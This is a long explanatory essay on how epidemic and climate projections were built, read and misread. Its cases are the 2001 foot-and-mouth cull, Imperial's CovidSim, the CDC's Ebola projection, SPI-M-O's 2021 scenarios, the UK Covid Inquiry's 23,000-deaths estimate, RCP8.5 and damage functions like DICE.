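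Lambs and calves probably account for much of the difference. The government admitted that it had not always kept accurate records of very young animals, and Farmers Weekly's *Labour accused of cull cover-up* reports a ministry spokesman as saying that the published figures left them out. For Dumfries and Galloway, the Scottish Executive counted 544,309 slaughtered animals and the ministry 332,516. If the ministry had missed the same share everywhere, 4 million would rise to about 6.5 million, and the total including the welfare schemes would be about 9 million. That is a rough upper estimate, since the ministry may have added some of the missing animals before it gave Parliament its figure.

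Most of these deaths did not result from the models. A separate cull of sheep within 3 kilometres of infected farms accounted for a quarter of the sheep killed for disease control. According to Donaldson, that cull did not come from modelling, and The Spectator (2002) pointed out that Anderson's inquiry could find no scientific evidence behind the original Scottish plan for it. Donaldson attributes "hundreds of thousands" of deaths to the 24-hour and 48-hour rule.

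### How CovidSim worked

CovidSim, the Imperial model that became famous in March 2020, was adapted from a program for planning against pandemic influenza. It is an individual-based model, meaning it tracks simulated people one by one. Ferguson and colleagues used census data to place these people in households and assigned them to schools and workplaces of realistic size and location. About a third of transmission happened at home, a third at school or work, and a third in the wider community.

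The team assumed that symptoms began an average of 5.1 days after infection. In the model, about 4.4 per cent of infected people went to hospital, 30 per cent of those needed intensive care, and half of the people in intensive care died. Overall, 0.9 per cent of infected people died, and the risk rose steeply with age. The team calibrated the number of early infections to the deaths recorded by 14 March.

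The team represented each policy as a change in how often people met. For household quarantine, they assumed that half of the affected households would comply, and that for 14 days people in those households would have 75 per cent fewer contacts in the community but twice as many with each other. They assumed that general social distancing would cut contacts at work by 25 per cent and contacts outside home, school and work by 75 per cent. These numbers were informed guesses, because nobody had measured how the British would respond to such rules.

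### What Report 9 projected

Imperial published the results on 16 March 2020 as Report 9. Ferguson and colleagues compared mitigation, which would slow the epidemic while immunity built up, with suppression, which would push R below 1 and keep infections low until a vaccine arrived. The table gives their results for Great Britain with R at 2.4. The ranges come from different thresholds for switching distancing and school closures on and off. Hospitals could provide at most about 5,000 intensive-care beds.

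| Policy | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | More than 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, household quarantine, distancing for over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Isolating cases, household quarantine, distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 beds |
| The same, with schools and universities closed | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 beds |

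Readers can roughly check the first row by hand. The model projected that 81 per cent of people would catch the virus. With a population of about 65 million and a death rate of 0.9 per cent among those infected, that gives about 470,000 deaths. The detailed simulation added little to this estimate, but it was necessary for comparing the policies further down.

The suppression figures cover two years and, with all four measures in use, depend on social distancing being in force for 71 to 78 per cent of that time. Ferguson and colleagues said plainly that if a government stopped early and had no vaccine, the epidemic would come back, and the projected later peak was larger the better the first suppression had worked. A country that could not keep the measures up would have postponed many of the deaths without preventing them.

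Report 9 also stated what it had left out. It did not consider the economic or ethical consequences of either strategy. Its estimate of 510,000 deaths excluded people who would die because hospitals were full, which made it too low, and ignored people choosing to stay at home, which made it too high. The report called it unlikely that people would carry on as normal. The first row was therefore a baseline for comparison, and no government was choosing between that outcome and a lockdown.

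Ministers had heard of these results before 16 March, as Imperial's work had been reaching the government for weeks through its scientific advisers. According to the report, the estimate of how many patients would need intensive care had doubled "in the last few days", after data came in from Italy and Britain. The health service had also become surer of how many beds it could add. With the same limit on beds, the older estimate would still have shown mitigation overwhelming the hospitals, with demand at four times capacity instead of eight.

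On the day Report 9 came out, the prime minister asked people to avoid unnecessary contact, and a week later he ordered them to stay at home. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) says that CovidSim played an important part in this change of course, and that other groups, including one at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, modelled the same kinds of measures. Hospital data from Italy pointed the same way, so the case for acting in March did not rest on CovidSim alone.

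### How uncertain the figures were

Edeling and colleagues tested how much errors in CovidSim's inputs would affect its output. Its input files contained 940 parameters, but many, such as those for vaccination, were irrelevant to COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers examined 60 and kept 19 for the final analysis. They gave each a plausible range and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

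The study compared the uncertainty in the model's inputs and output using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The output's coefficient was about three times the average for the inputs in one scenario and about twice the average in the other. The much-quoted figure of 300 per cent comes from the first of these. Roughly, if the inputs are uncertain by 10 per cent, the projected deaths are uncertain by 20 to 30 per cent.

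Three parameters caused half of the variation in deaths in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before patients isolated themselves, and how much distancing reduced contacts. The last two depend on how people behave.

Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths in the first scenario. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and a few came out five or six times higher. Even so, the simulated epidemic started too late and killed too few people to match the deaths Britain recorded, though the second scenario came closer.

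The poor fit would have mattered a great deal to anyone who took 8,700 as a forecast, but Edeling and colleagues stress that the Imperial team never claimed it could predict the deaths of the coming months, and Britain did not follow the exact rules of either scenario. The errors also matter less for the choice between strategies. Six times 8,700 is about 52,000, which is only a fifth of the deaths projected under the best mitigation policy. The same uncertain inputs would have changed the mitigation figure too, but only a very large drop in it would have reversed the ranking.

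### The lost month

Baroness Hallett's UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Module 2 Report* on government decisions in November 2025 and found the opposite fault. According to the report, the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast all knew that up to 80 per cent of people could catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, with a very significant loss of life. It had also become clear that the test and trace system could not cope with a pandemic. The governments still did too little, and the Inquiry calls February 2020 "a lost month".

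A reasonable worst case is a planning figure for the worst outcome that officials consider plausible, not a forecast. Even a small chance of disaster can justify a lot of preparation. If ministers had thought there was only a 10 per cent chance of half a million deaths, that would still have meant 50,000 deaths on average. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that they instead relied partly on misleading assurances that Britain was well prepared. This was underreliance, because they gave too little weight to a projection they already had and too much to untested assurances.

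The Inquiry attributes about 23,000 deaths to a week's delay in locking down, NDTV reported. It also found that earlier and milder restrictions might have made the lockdown of 23 March shorter or unnecessary, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. It therefore does not conclude that Britain should simply have locked down more.

### Acting at once or waiting for data

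A government can lift a lockdown but cannot reverse a cull, which is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before a cull. However, lifting a lockdown does not give back the schooling and income people lost during it, and the harm caused by waiting for evidence also matters.

Waiting to act on COVID-19 risked many deaths, which would have been as irreversible as a cull. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that early infections doubled every five days, so a week's delay would multiply them by about 2.6. New measures would then not begin to help hospitals for another two to three weeks, because people fall seriously ill some time after infection.

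The harm that waiting would have done in 2001 is harder to judge. If infection had peaked by 21 March, a pause of a week or two would have led to the loss of few extra farms, and reported cases might have started to fall in that time. If it had not peaked, many more farms could have been lost. Tildesley and colleagues argue that culling too little is a much greater risk than culling too much. In their simulations, culling adjoining farms needlessly in Surrey added two farms to the total, while failing to do so in Cumbria added about 3,000. This is a good argument for acting under uncertainty, but it is based only on the number of farms. It leaves out the distress of the people who lost healthy animals and the vets' time, which Donaldson thought the adjoining-farm cull took from more urgent work.

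In 2001, the government could also have taken an intermediate option by putting every available vet on the 24-hour rule, which both the modellers and the Pirbright experts supported, and delaying the adjoining-farm cull until it had the next week's figures. In Tildesley and colleagues' simulations, faster killing without that cull spared about 1,250 farms, roughly half the benefit they credit to the cull as vets carried it out. Ministers had even less drastic options in February 2020. They could have expanded testing and contact tracing, then wound them down in the spring if the virus had faded away.

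## How projections came to be read as forecasts and facts

Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths if the government did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour. A forecast of how many deaths to expect would also have had to account for how likely those assumptions were to hold.

Suppose a model projects 10,000 deaths if people go on mixing as they do now and 2,000 if they become more careful. If there is a 20 per cent chance that they carry on as now, the expected number of deaths is 0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 2,000, or 3,600. A newspaper that reports 10,000 expected deaths is wrong by a factor of almost three, even if the model is perfect. Publishing the figure may also frighten people. If that reduces the chance that they carry on as now to 5 per cent, expected deaths drop to 2,400. The projection is then self-defeating, because publishing it has made the behaviour it assumes less likely.

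A forecaster could in principle allow for this reaction. Suppose 900 people would die if nobody issued a forecast, and for every 100 deaths forecast, people take precautions that prevent 50. A forecast of 900 would prevent 450 deaths and so be twice the actual toll, while a forecast of 600 would prevent 300 and come true. But the forecaster would have to know how strongly people react, and epidemic modellers seldom do.

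Self-defeating projections are also hard to judge afterwards. If few people die after a frightening projection, the warning may have worked, or the model may have been too pessimistic from the start. There is some evidence about which explanation fits the 2014 Ebola epidemic, because the agency that issued the warning later estimated how many cases the response had prevented.

### The Ebola projection of 2014

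By the end of August 2014, the World Health Organization had counted 3,685 Ebola cases in West Africa. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built a spreadsheet model, EbolaResponse, to estimate how many more there might be in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, assumed that a patient was infectious for six days and that the number of people he or she infected depended on the place of care. A patient in a treatment unit infected 0.12 others on average. A patient at home or in the community infected 0.18 with precautions, including safe burial, and 1.8 without them. In their Liberian scenario, 10 per cent of patients started out in treatment units and 8 per cent in the safer community settings, which gives an average of

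0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5

At that rate the epidemic grows. If 25 per cent of patients are in treatment units and 45 per cent are in safer community settings, the average falls to about 0.65 new infections per patient and the epidemic dies out. The CDC based its target of isolating 70 per cent of patients on this calculation.

The researchers adjusted the infection rates, the shares of patients in each setting and the number of cases arriving from elsewhere until the model's curve matched reported cases up to late August. They judged the match by eye. About two weeks later, the model's figures for both countries were within 10 per cent of the reported ones.

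Meltzer and colleagues then ran the model to 20 January 2015, assuming no new measures and no change in behaviour. Reported cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days, and faster in Liberia. Starting from about 8,000 cases at the end of September, just over six doublings in sixteen weeks give 550,000. The projection ran nearly five months past the last data, but they wrote that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months.

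The figure of 1.4 million came from a correction for unreported cases. For 28 August, the model implied that Ebola patients in Liberia were occupying 143 beds, but experts put the number at 320. The researchers concluded that the true number of cases was about 2.5 times the reported number, and multiplied the projected 550,000 cases by roughly that factor. The ratio of 320 to 143 is about 2.2, and with a factor of 2.5 the model gave 367 beds, more than the experts had estimated. Some units had perhaps turned patients away, which would justify a higher factor than 2.2. The correction was based on a comparison for one country on one day, and it added about 850,000 cases to a projection for two countries almost five months later. In January 2015 the CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) lowered the factor to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone.

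The paper's abstract left out the January figures and ended by calling the higher projections "very unlikely" once the planned measures were in place. However, the CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) put the 1.4 million figure in its opening summary, with the condition attached, and called the estimates "a warning and a call to action". The news agency AFP dropped the condition from its headline, *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015* (Sheridan, 2014). The article called the figure a worst-case scenario, which was also slightly wrong, because the CDC had extended the current trend rather than looked for the worst outcome.

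The epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*. The fair comparison is with the uncorrected projection of 550,000, which is 19 times larger than the final case count, because both figures cover only reported cases. People often compare the count with the corrected projection of 1.4 million instead, which is 49 times larger.

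### Whether the Ebola warning prevented the cases

CDC officials have defended the projection by pointing to its effect on the response. *Ebola in West Africa*, the agency's account of its own role, calls the model "key to increasing the speed and scale" of the response. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, notes that ten countries had given about $2.2 billion by March 2015. The timing weakens the claim a little. The September paper already mentioned commitments that the US government and others had recently announced, so its publication cannot have prompted those, though officials may have seen the results beforehand.

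A better test is how many cases the response prevented. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, report that the model had projected about 23,000 cases in Liberia by 31 October without further action, and that the country reported 6,525, about 16,500 fewer. Using the same model, the CDC estimated that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October, a little over half of the difference. Measures from before 23 September may explain some of the rest, and an independent model might have given a different share.

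Liberians also changed their behaviour without waiting for foreign aid. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* describes a simulation of one Liberian county, fitted to cases from June and July. Even with the extra treatment beds that the county later received, half of the runs produced at least 13,411 cases by 1 November, far more than occurred. The model fitted well only when the researchers assumed that people gradually became more aware of the disease. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* offers another explanation. Some people were much more exposed than others, so the virus ran short of people who were easy to infect while most of the population was still susceptible. That would have slowed the epidemic even if nobody had heard a warning.

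Chretien and colleagues reviewed 66 published studies and found that most forecasts, like the CDC's, predicted many more cases than occurred. The CDC's warning therefore probably helped, but its model would probably have overshot even without the warning.

As with other epidemic models, the paper's comparisons between scenarios deserved more trust than its projected total for January. In one set of runs, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day if the expansion of treatment units began on 23 September, and at 4,178 if it began a month later. That difference gave officials a good reason to hurry, even if they doubted the January total.

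### July 2021

England planned to lift its remaining legal limits on social contact on 19 July 2021. On 7 July, SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021) set out what might follow. In the University of Warwick's model, with its standard assumptions about vaccines, hospital admissions peaked at between 500 and 950 a day if people took about seven months to return to their old habits, and at between 1,300 and 4,800 if they took one month. According to a critique by Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell, *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, admissions ranged from 100 to 10,000 a day across all the models and scenarios.

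Reported cases peaked at about 45,000 a day on 16 July, three days before the restrictions ended, and then stayed near 30,000 from August to November. Hospital admissions peaked at around 1,000 a day. This was within the projected range, but Streicher and colleagues object that a range whose top is a hundred times its bottom is useless for planning. They compare it to catering for a party of between 100 and 10,000 guests. They also found that, until about the end of July, admissions were above even the top of the range.

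They go too far when they write that following SAGE's advice would have meant preparing 9,000 beds too many. The 9,000 is a difference in daily admissions, and SPI-M-O did not ask for beds on that scale in its summary. It asked the government to have contingency plans and to start using them when admissions reached half the level that hospitals could not sustain, because infections already under way would probably double admissions whatever anyone did next. A plan with a trigger is a sensible way to use a very wide range of projections.

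The modellers' own reviews were more favourable. The *SAGE 95 minutes* from September 2021 recorded that August admissions had matched some scenarios, while deaths and bed occupancy were lower than the central assumptions implied. In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022) found that admissions up to September had mostly stayed within the Warwick model's 95 per cent intervals.

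Some of the July statements were forecasts, however. SPI-M-O wrote that the prevalence of infection would "almost certainly" remain extremely high for the rest of the summer. It stated no conditions, although its models assumed that people would not react to rising infections. On television on 18 July, Ferguson called it "almost inevitable" that cases would reach 100,000 a day, but they did not come close. SPI-M-O's statement is harder to judge, because it never defined "extremely high", and 30,000 cases a day is still a high level of infection.

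Cases fell partly because of the "pingdemic", a surge of phone alerts telling people they had been near someone infected. Medley later said it cut transmission more in three days than any lockdown had. The alerts multiplied because so many people had the virus, so rising infections helped to slow further spread, an effect the central scenarios had left out.

### December 2021

Five months later the Omicron variant was doubling about every two days in Britain. England had light restrictions known as Plan B, and ministers were considering a return to stricter rules from earlier in the year, called Step 2 and Step 1, of which Step 1 was the stricter. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) gave these ranges for the daily peaks in England:

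| Policy | Infections | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B continues | 600,000–2 million | 3,000–10,000 | 600–6,000 |
| Rules equivalent to Step 2 | 400,000–1.5 million | 3,000–7,000 | 500–3,000 |
| Rules equivalent to Step 1 | 200,000–1 million | 1,500–5,000 | 200–2,000 |

The government kept Plan B. Deaths peaked at a weekly average of 202 a day, a third of the lowest projection for that policy (600) and about the same as the lowest projection for Step 1. An MP quoted a different count of about 285, still less than half of 600.

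Above the table, SPI-M-O had written that the numbers were "not forecasts or predictions". The wording became less cautious as the numbers moved through government. SPI-M-O had said that Plan B scenarios "generally" led to at least 3,000 admissions a day. The next day's *SAGE 99 Minute* (2021) stated that modelling "indicates a peak of at least 3,000". A briefing paper, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published, listed the ranges as what staying with Plan B "would mean". It named the main uncertainties underneath, but a hurried reader could easily have taken the list for a forecast.

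Medley gave the modellers' reply to MPs in March 2022 (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2022). He said SPI-M-O's job was to lay out the range of possibilities. It deliberately gave no probabilities, because it could not know how dangerous the variant was, what the government would decide or how the public would react. He compared this to a savings plan that shows what an investor would receive at several interest rates, but not which rate to expect. He also thought the ministers who kept Plan B had clearly not taken the figures as predictions.

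Medley gave two main reasons why events turned out better. People had cut their contacts sharply around 15 December, about as much as in an earlier lockdown, and Omicron passed from person to person faster than the modellers had assumed. With infections doubling every two days, a five-day gap between one infection and the next implies an R of about 5.7, but a three-day gap implies only 2.8. An epidemic with a lower R infects fewer people before immunity stops it.

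The modellers had considered that Omicron might be milder than the previous variant, Delta. In SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021), the Warwick model still produced between 3,000 and 9,000 hospital admissions a day with Omicron's severity set at a fifth of Delta's. Lower severity alone therefore cannot explain the gap between the projections and what happened.

People may have changed their behaviour in response to warnings, but not in response to the published table, which came out on 18 December, after they had begun to stay at home. Ministers had announced faster booster vaccinations on 12 December, and the news about Omicron had been alarming for two weeks. If people's caution kept a warning from coming true, they were reacting to this general alarm.

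### Whether a scenario can be scored

Streicher and colleagues argue that scenarios can be tested, because a projection of what will happen under Plan B becomes a forecast once the government adopts Plan B, and anyone can then compare it with events. By that test, the December projection failed badly: the outcome fell outside its range, even though the range had a tenfold spread.

The argument is right about policy, but SPI-M-O's scenarios also assumed that people would not change their behaviour more than they had under equivalent rules in the past. The government followed the policy the scenarios assumed, but people changed their behaviour more than expected. Strictly speaking, the outcome therefore doesn't show what the models would have got wrong if people had behaved as assumed.

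If this defence is right, the models were somewhat less useful. A minister choosing whether to keep Plan B needs to know what will happen under Plan B, including how people will react to a frightening new variant. A projection that holds that reaction fixed does not answer the question. An MP suggested to Medley that Danish modellers had come closer by including voluntary changes in behaviour. Medley replied that, as he understood it, their model simply assumed that people become more careful when admissions reach a certain level. He said British modellers had left this out, and added, "Maybe that is an error." He also said that he had hoped reality would be worse than the lowest scenario, and that this time it was not. So the December ranges fell short of what SPI-M-O wanted from them, whether they are called projections or forecasts. Keeling and colleagues, who also describe their projections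 as "what if" scenarios, accept that these must stay broadly consistent with events to be useful for planning.

Streicher and colleagues, who contrast SAGE with South Africa's modelling consortium, also argue that the numbers looked implausible at the time. Dividing the highest figure for deaths by the highest for admissions gives 60 per cent, although the share of hospital patients who died had fallen from 43 per cent in England's first wave to 16 per cent with Delta. This comparison is not quite fair, because SPI-M-O stated that its ranges combined several scenarios and that the figures in a row did not come from a single scenario. But even the lowest figures give 20 per cent, and the table did not show which figures could occur together.

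When modellers refused to give probabilities, people supplied their own. Medley acknowledged that the media picked out the worst cases and that readers treated them as predictions. The MP questioning him pointed out that a precaution may be sensible against a one-in-twenty danger but not against a one-in-ten-thousand danger. Even a rough statement that 6,000 deaths a day was very unlikely would have helped ministers more than a range alone.

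### The 23,000 deaths

People could at least compare the Ebola and Omicron figures with what happened. An estimate of how many people would have lived if Britain had locked down earlier cannot be checked against events, because the earlier lockdown never happened. Readers can judge the estimate's reliability only from how its authors describe it.

In the summary of its report on government decisions, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry wrote that modelling "has established" that deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 "would have been reduced by 48%", or about 23,000, if a lockdown had been imposed on or immediately after 16 March. The percentage came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Knock and colleagues. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 itself by subtracting the model's estimate from the actual number of deaths.

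On 19 February 2026 Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote to the Inquiry about this sentence. His first objection was that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of a result that depended on unavoidable assumptions, and could mislead the public. He did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about when the government should have acted.

His second objection was that the summary misdescribed what the modellers had simulated. It described the effect of moving only the stay-at-home order of 23 March a week earlier, but Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March earlier.

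The benefit of an earlier lockdown depends on whether the voluntary advice also comes earlier. Suppose infections double in a week without any measures and grow by half in a week of voluntary advice. If 100 people are newly infected each day on 9 March, there will be 200 a day on 16 March, when the advice begins, and 300 on 23 March, when lockdown begins. If both measures come a week earlier, lockdown begins at 150 infections a day, half as many. If only the lockdown comes earlier, it begins at 200, a third fewer. The more the advice slowed the spread, the less of the benefit comes from moving the lockdown alone. The advice may have worked well, at least in London. Streicher and colleagues fitted a recent model to the city's case data and found that R had probably dropped below 1 before 23 March.

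Ben Connah, secretary of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, replied the same day in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026). He conceded that "established" was "too definitive" and that the summary had not expressed the uncertainty well enough. He pointed out that the main report was more careful. It said that researchers "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented 23,000 deaths, and it explained that such modelling rests on assumptions. The Inquiry dropped these qualifications when it condensed about 800 pages into a short summary, the part that most journalists and readers use. Humpherson noted how much weight the media had then put on the number.

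Connah stood by the Inquiry's finding that the government should have imposed a lockdown a week earlier and that this would have saved many thousands of lives. He said the finding rested on all the written and oral evidence, and the model only illustrated it. That defence is reasonable for the broad finding. Even in the made-up example, a third of the roughly 48,000 deaths implied by the Inquiry's figures would be about 16,000.

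His answer to the second objection was weaker. He wrote that the paper by Knock and colleagues had not made clear that it accounted for the voluntary measures, and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". The paper's lack of clarity explains the mistake, but the summary still attached the number to a policy that the modellers had not simulated.

The Inquiry had eight more reports to publish, and Connah said it had introduced stronger checks on how summaries and similar documents present statistics. Its *Inquiry Module Reports* page now mentions both letters beside the report. Checking the summary against the main report would have caught the word "established", but probably not the error about the voluntary measures, which the regulator found only by asking the modeller what he had done.

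## How climate scenarios and damage estimates spread beyond their purpose

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry dropped its caveats when it condensed its own report, and climate figures pass through more people than that. Energy modellers write a scenario of future emissions, climate modellers calculate the warming it would cause, and economists turn the warming into lost income. A bank supervisor may then use that loss to test whether a bank could survive it. People at the end of this chain rarely know what the modellers at the start assumed.

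### How RCP8.5 was built

In the late 2000s, climate modellers wanted standard greenhouse gas pathways so that they could compare their results, but their models ran so slowly that they could use only a handful. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers reviewed 324 published scenarios and settled on four Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs. The number in each name is the radiative forcing in 2100, the extra heat trapped by greenhouse gases and other human influences, in watts per square metre. The researchers spaced the pathways widely enough to produce distinguishable climates and chose an even number so that none would be the obvious middle one.

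RCP8.5 was the highest. It came from IIASA, the research centre behind the 1981 energy scenarios, and from a later version of the same MESSAGE model. Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *RCP 8.5*, assumed a world of 12 billion people in 2100, with slow growth in income, no climate policy and little progress in clean technology. Coal use rises almost tenfold. (Later accounts give a multiple of five or six and a half, probably because they count from a year when the world already burned more coal.)

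A modest-looking assumption about energy efficiency can substantially increase a scenario's projected energy use. In RCP8.5, the energy needed per dollar of output falls by 0.5 per cent a year, while the historical average was about 1 per cent. Over a century, the slower rate cuts energy use per dollar by 39 per cent and the faster one by 63 per cent, so the same economy needs about two-thirds more energy in 2100 at the slower rate.

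Van Vuuren and colleagues put RCP8.5 near the 90th percentile of the published scenarios without climate policy. They warned readers not to treat the RCPs as forecasts and attached "no likelihood or preference" to any of them. The percentile describes what modellers had chosen to publish, and they often publish extreme cases to explore their effects, so it does not mean RCP8.5 had a 10 per cent chance of happening.

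### How it became "business as usual"

Part of the confusion about RCP8.5 began with its designers. Riahi and colleagues called it "a relatively conservative business as usual case", meaning that it was at the high end of possible scenarios without climate policy. Riahi later told the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. Hausfather (2019) reports in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that hundreds of later papers called the scenario "business as usual" without the qualification.

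RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four RCPs that its modellers had produced without any climate policy, so researchers who wanted to show a world that did nothing about climate change would naturally choose it. The RCPs were meant to be a stopgap until energy modellers finished a fuller set, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which included several scenarios without climate policy. But the SSPs came out in 2017, about five years late, and by then researchers were in the habit of using RCP8.5.

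Studies in distant fields adopted the label. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, about experiments on coral reefs, describes RCP8.5 as the business-as-usual scenario. A South Korean policy study, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, calls RCP8.5 a "prediction" of business as usual and compares it with RCP4.5 to estimate what climate policy would achieve. Van Vuuren and colleagues had warned against this comparison. Different teams had built the two pathways with different models and assumptions about population and technology, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of policy.

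### The criticism and the defence

In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst-case pathway as the most likely outcome. Clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off, so the pathway was becoming less plausible every year. Other critics had already questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal to follow it.

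Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 in the same year. Their main argument, quoted in Woodwell Climate Research Center's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, was that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 per cent of the pathway. They also argued that RCP8.5 was the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies, and that decisions made today mostly concern that period.

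RCP8.5's match with past emissions is weak evidence about 2100. If emissions grow by 1 per cent a year on one pathway and 2 per cent on another, cumulative emissions differ by only about 7 per cent after fifteen years, but annual emissions differ by a factor of 2.5 by the ninety-fifth year. The argument about 2050 is better, because a city planning a drain to last thirty years doesn't need to know how much coal will be burned in the 2090s. But that argument doesn't justify using RCP8.5 to describe the end of the century, as many studies did.

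Researchers have other good reasons to run a very high scenario. The effects of warming are easier to distinguish from natural variation, and the climate may respond more strongly than expected. When researchers fed RCP8.5's emissions into models that calculate how much carbon the land and oceans absorb, average forcing was about 8.75 instead of 8.5. Detlef van Vuuren told Hausfather that such a scenario was useful as long as its users described it as high-end.

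Estimates of how likely these emissions are vary widely. Hausfather reports that one group of energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5 per cent chance if there were no climate policy, while a study co-written by William Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding it at 35 per cent. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) used a newer set of probabilistic projections and found a chance well below 1 per cent that emissions in 2100 would exceed those of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. Because these estimates came from different methods, an official who needed a probability would have had to decide which method to rely on.

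### The scenarios of 2026

The next major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, will draw on seven new scenarios. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call the emissions in the older SSP5-8.5 scenario "implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. Their new High scenario assumes that governments roll back existing policies. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) estimates that it leads to about half as much carbon dioxide as SSP5-8.5, and to 3.3°C of warming in 2100 rather than 4.7°C.

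President Trump treated a high-end scenario as a prediction when he wrote that the United Nations had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" People who had called RCP8.5 business as usual made the same mistake. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster also reject the opposite claim, that progress in policy and technology explains the whole drop in projected warming. They compare current policies with the average of the older scenarios without new climate policy, which gave about 3.5°C of warming. By that measure, policy and technology account for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference between RCP8.5 and the current-policy scenario, and the remaining 1°C was never likely to happen.

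A lower emissions scenario does not rule out high warming. The new High scenario gives a range of 2.6 to 4.4°C because scientists are unsure how strongly the climate will respond. Planners can still prepare for 4°C, but they should now justify it by the possibility of a sensitive climate rather than a coal boom.

Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and again give no probabilities. They say they expect people to consider the extreme scenarios less likely than those in between, which is more guidance than the RCPs came with. However, the new set has an odd number of scenarios, and one of them, called Medium, extends today's policies and leads to 2.9°C. The researchers say it should not be treated as the most likely outcome, but busy readers will probably treat it that way, as they did with RCP8.5.

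### Turning degrees into money

To compare the cost of cutting emissions with the harm avoided, economists need a damage function, a formula that converts warming into lost output. The best-known one belongs to DICE, a model of the climate and the world economy that Nordhaus developed. In the 2016 version,

loss (per cent of world output) = 0.236 × T²

where T is warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times. Three degrees costs 0.236 × 9, or about 2.1 per cent, and six degrees costs 0.236 × 36, or about 8.5 per cent. Because of the square, each extra degree costs more than the one before.

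The choice of baseline also greatly affects the estimated benefit of a policy, even if the damage function is perfect. The South Korean study gives warming of 4.8°C for RCP8.5 and 2.8°C for RCP4.5. Under the DICE formula, reducing warming from 4.8°C to 2.8°C saves about 3.6 per cent of output. If the world without new policy was heading for 3.5°C, reaching 2.8°C saves only about 1.0 per cent, so using the worst case as the baseline makes the benefit look three and a half times larger.

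Nordhaus fitted the coefficient to a survey of published damage estimates and added a quarter for harms those studies had left out. In a 2013 article, *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, the economist Robert Pindyck objected that damage functions of this kind have almost no basis in theory or data. Nothing in economics implies that losses rise with the square of warming. Nobody has observed a modern economy at 4 or 6°C of warming, so a formula that fits the available estimates reasonably well may be badly wrong where the danger is greatest. Nordhaus had made a similar criticism of Forrester forty years earlier, accusing him of "Measurement without Data."

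In 2012, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed an alternative damage function, adding a term that is negligible at low temperatures and grows very fast at high ones. He chose the term so that 6°C of warming would destroy half of world output, a figure based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Warming | Loss in DICE (2016) | Loss in Weitzman's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
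| 4°C | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 8.5% | 50% |

The formulas are practically the same at 2°C but imply completely different policies at 6°C, and no data from the present climate could show which of them is right.

The best argument for using such models anyway is that governments cannot avoid putting a value on climate damage. In 2007 a US appeals court faulted a fuel-economy rule because the government had left the benefit of lower carbon emissions out of its calculations, in effect valuing it at zero. A government working group then averaged the results of DICE and two similar models, and in 2010 it arrived at a central estimate of $21 for the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which officials could use in rules on cars and appliances. A written formula also lets critics see its assumptions and replace the part they dispute, as Weitzman did.

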